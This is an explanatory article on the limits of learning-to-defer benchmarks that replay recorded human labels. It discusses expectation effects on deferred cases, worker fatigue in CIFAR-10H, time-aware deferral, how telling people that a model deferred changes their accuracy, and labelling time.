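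The researchers suggest a *test-taker's effect* as the explanation. Students who give the same answer to several exam questions in a row may start to doubt themselves and change a correct answer, because they expect the answers to vary. The results don't fit the better-known *prevalence effect*, in which people miss a target, such as a weapon in luggage, more often when it is rare, because that effect would have lowered accuracy on the rare class.

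As further support, the researchers examined participants' switches from one answer to the other. In the skewed sets, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers, but this could happen even if nobody paid attention to runs. In the mostly smooth set, long runs are usually runs of "smooth", so the switch that ends them is usually to "non-smooth", an answer that was right only about 20% of the time. Even if each answer were independent of the one before, the accuracy of switches would fall from about 64% after a single answer to 43% after five identical ones. The nearly even split of answers is better evidence for the explanation, although people may also have judged each galaxy by contrast with the others they had seen.

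Participants had some reason to expect balanced classes, since they first saw six examples of each and the instructions didn't mention the proportions. A radiologist who has spent years reading mostly normal X-rays probably wouldn't expect half of them to show a pneumothorax. The researchers suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which would be a simple remedy if it works.

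The galaxies were also clearer than those a system would defer in practice, because the researchers removed edge-on galaxies, poor images and any galaxy on which fewer than 60% of the original volunteers agreed. People might rely even more on their expectations when images are more ambiguous. Everyone knew that the model had deferred the galaxies, so the study compares different deferred sets with each other rather than deferred cases with ordinary labelling.

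Even so, the effect is large enough to matter for the benchmarks. On Galaxy Zoo at 90% coverage, deferring added 1.0 point of accuracy. A 10-point drop in human accuracy on the 10% of cases deferred would cancel that gain.

### Accuracy that changes during a session

Most benchmarks also discard the order in which people gave their answers. The raw CIFAR-10H data preserve it, so Mou and colleagues could follow each worker through 200 images. They found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves, nine of whom had passed the attention checks. If every worker had been 95% accurate throughout, chance would produce about one such drop among 2,571 people. Most of the declines are therefore probably real, but they affect fewer than 1% of workers.

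Mou and colleagues based simulated experts on three of these workers. Worker 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Worker 1004 briefly fell to about 15% accuracy and recovered. Worker 54 improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers smoothed each worker's record into an accuracy curve with 50 time steps.

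With an expert like this, the best rule compares the classifier with the human's accuracy at that moment. A decline changes the decision only if it takes the person from above the classifier's chance of being right to below it. An ordinary deferral system learns the person's average accuracy and applies the same rule all session. Mou and colleagues added a recurrent network, which tracks the position in the session and whether the person's most recent deferred answers were right. They tested both systems with the simulated experts and with the workers' real answers in their original order:

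| Worker | Simulated, ignoring time | Simulated, using time | Real answers, ignoring time | Real answers, using time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 96.1% |

The improvement with real answers is statistically significant for the first two workers but not for the third. The accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers that the researchers later replayed, so these results are less independent than they look. The system had in effect learned when worker 454 would start to fail. Feedback on the worker's recent answers added at most 0.4 points in the simulated test, so nearly all of the improvement came from knowing the curve in advance. The same person's accuracy could follow a different curve in a new session.

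When Mou and colleagues changed the simulated expert after training, the system's lead often shrank. For worker 1004, a temporary 15-point drop that was absent from training reduced the lead from 2.2 points to 0.7 while the drop lasted.

Replay also can't show how deferral would affect fatigue. Worker 454 started to fail after labelling about 120 images in a row. A system that handled half of those images might have kept the worker accurate for longer, or tired the worker sooner by sending only the hard ones.

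As evidence of similar changes among clinicians, Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. For their own X-ray experiment, they simulated a radiologist whose accuracy followed a fatigue pattern over a working week. Changes within the accuracy range of real radiologists were too small to alter the deferral decisions, so the researchers amplified them until accuracy varied between 50% and 100%. Their method did better than ordinary deferral under these conditions, but they describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform.

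### Knowing that the model deferred

A person who receives a deferred case may know that the model deferred it, and may also see the label it would have given. The people who labelled datasets such as CIFAR-10H had neither piece of information.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of message by asking participants whether an animal was present in 80 wildlife-camera photographs, all of which a model had deferred. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but didn't see its prediction.

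The researchers chose photographs so that the model was right on only half of them, which made its predictions worthless on average. That split was artificial, but a good rejector also tends to defer cases that the model often gets wrong, so showing the model's prediction on deferred cases is risky. According to Palomba and colleagues' summary, announcing the deferral helped on photographs the model had classified correctly but had no significant effect on those it had got wrong.

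A similar message had a harmful effect in a clinical study. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) had clinicians make every decision themselves, with a model's predictions shown on some cases and withheld on others. Withholding predictions reduced some of the harm from inaccurate ones. But clinicians who knew that the model had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, missing more of the answers that applied. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find.

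Because one study showed a benefit and the other a harm, researchers can't correct replayed scores by a fixed amount. Collab-CXR, the chest X-ray dataset with readings made with and without AI help, directly records the effect of seeing a model's output. But it covers only one model, and radiologists might respond differently to another model's mistakes.

### Time and extra information

Coverage treats every deferred case as the same amount of work. CIFAR-10H workers took about 4.5 seconds per image on average, but a system that defers mostly blurred images would probably take more of their time per image. Two systems with the same coverage could therefore take up different amounts of human time. The raw CIFAR-10H data include response times, so researchers could report the share of labelling time a system uses as well as the share of images it defers. Those times would still come from people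 who saw easy images between the hard ones.

Recorded labels reflect only the information that people had when they gave them. Palomba and colleagues define the human as someone who may see more than the model, but then assume that both see the same input to keep the notation simple. The assumption holds for CIFAR-10H, whose workers saw only the small photographs. But if a dataset's readings come from X-rays alone, a benchmark that replays them will probably underestimate how much it would help to defer to a radiologist who also has the patient's history. The underestimate may be largest where the image is ambiguous and the history would settle the diagnosis.
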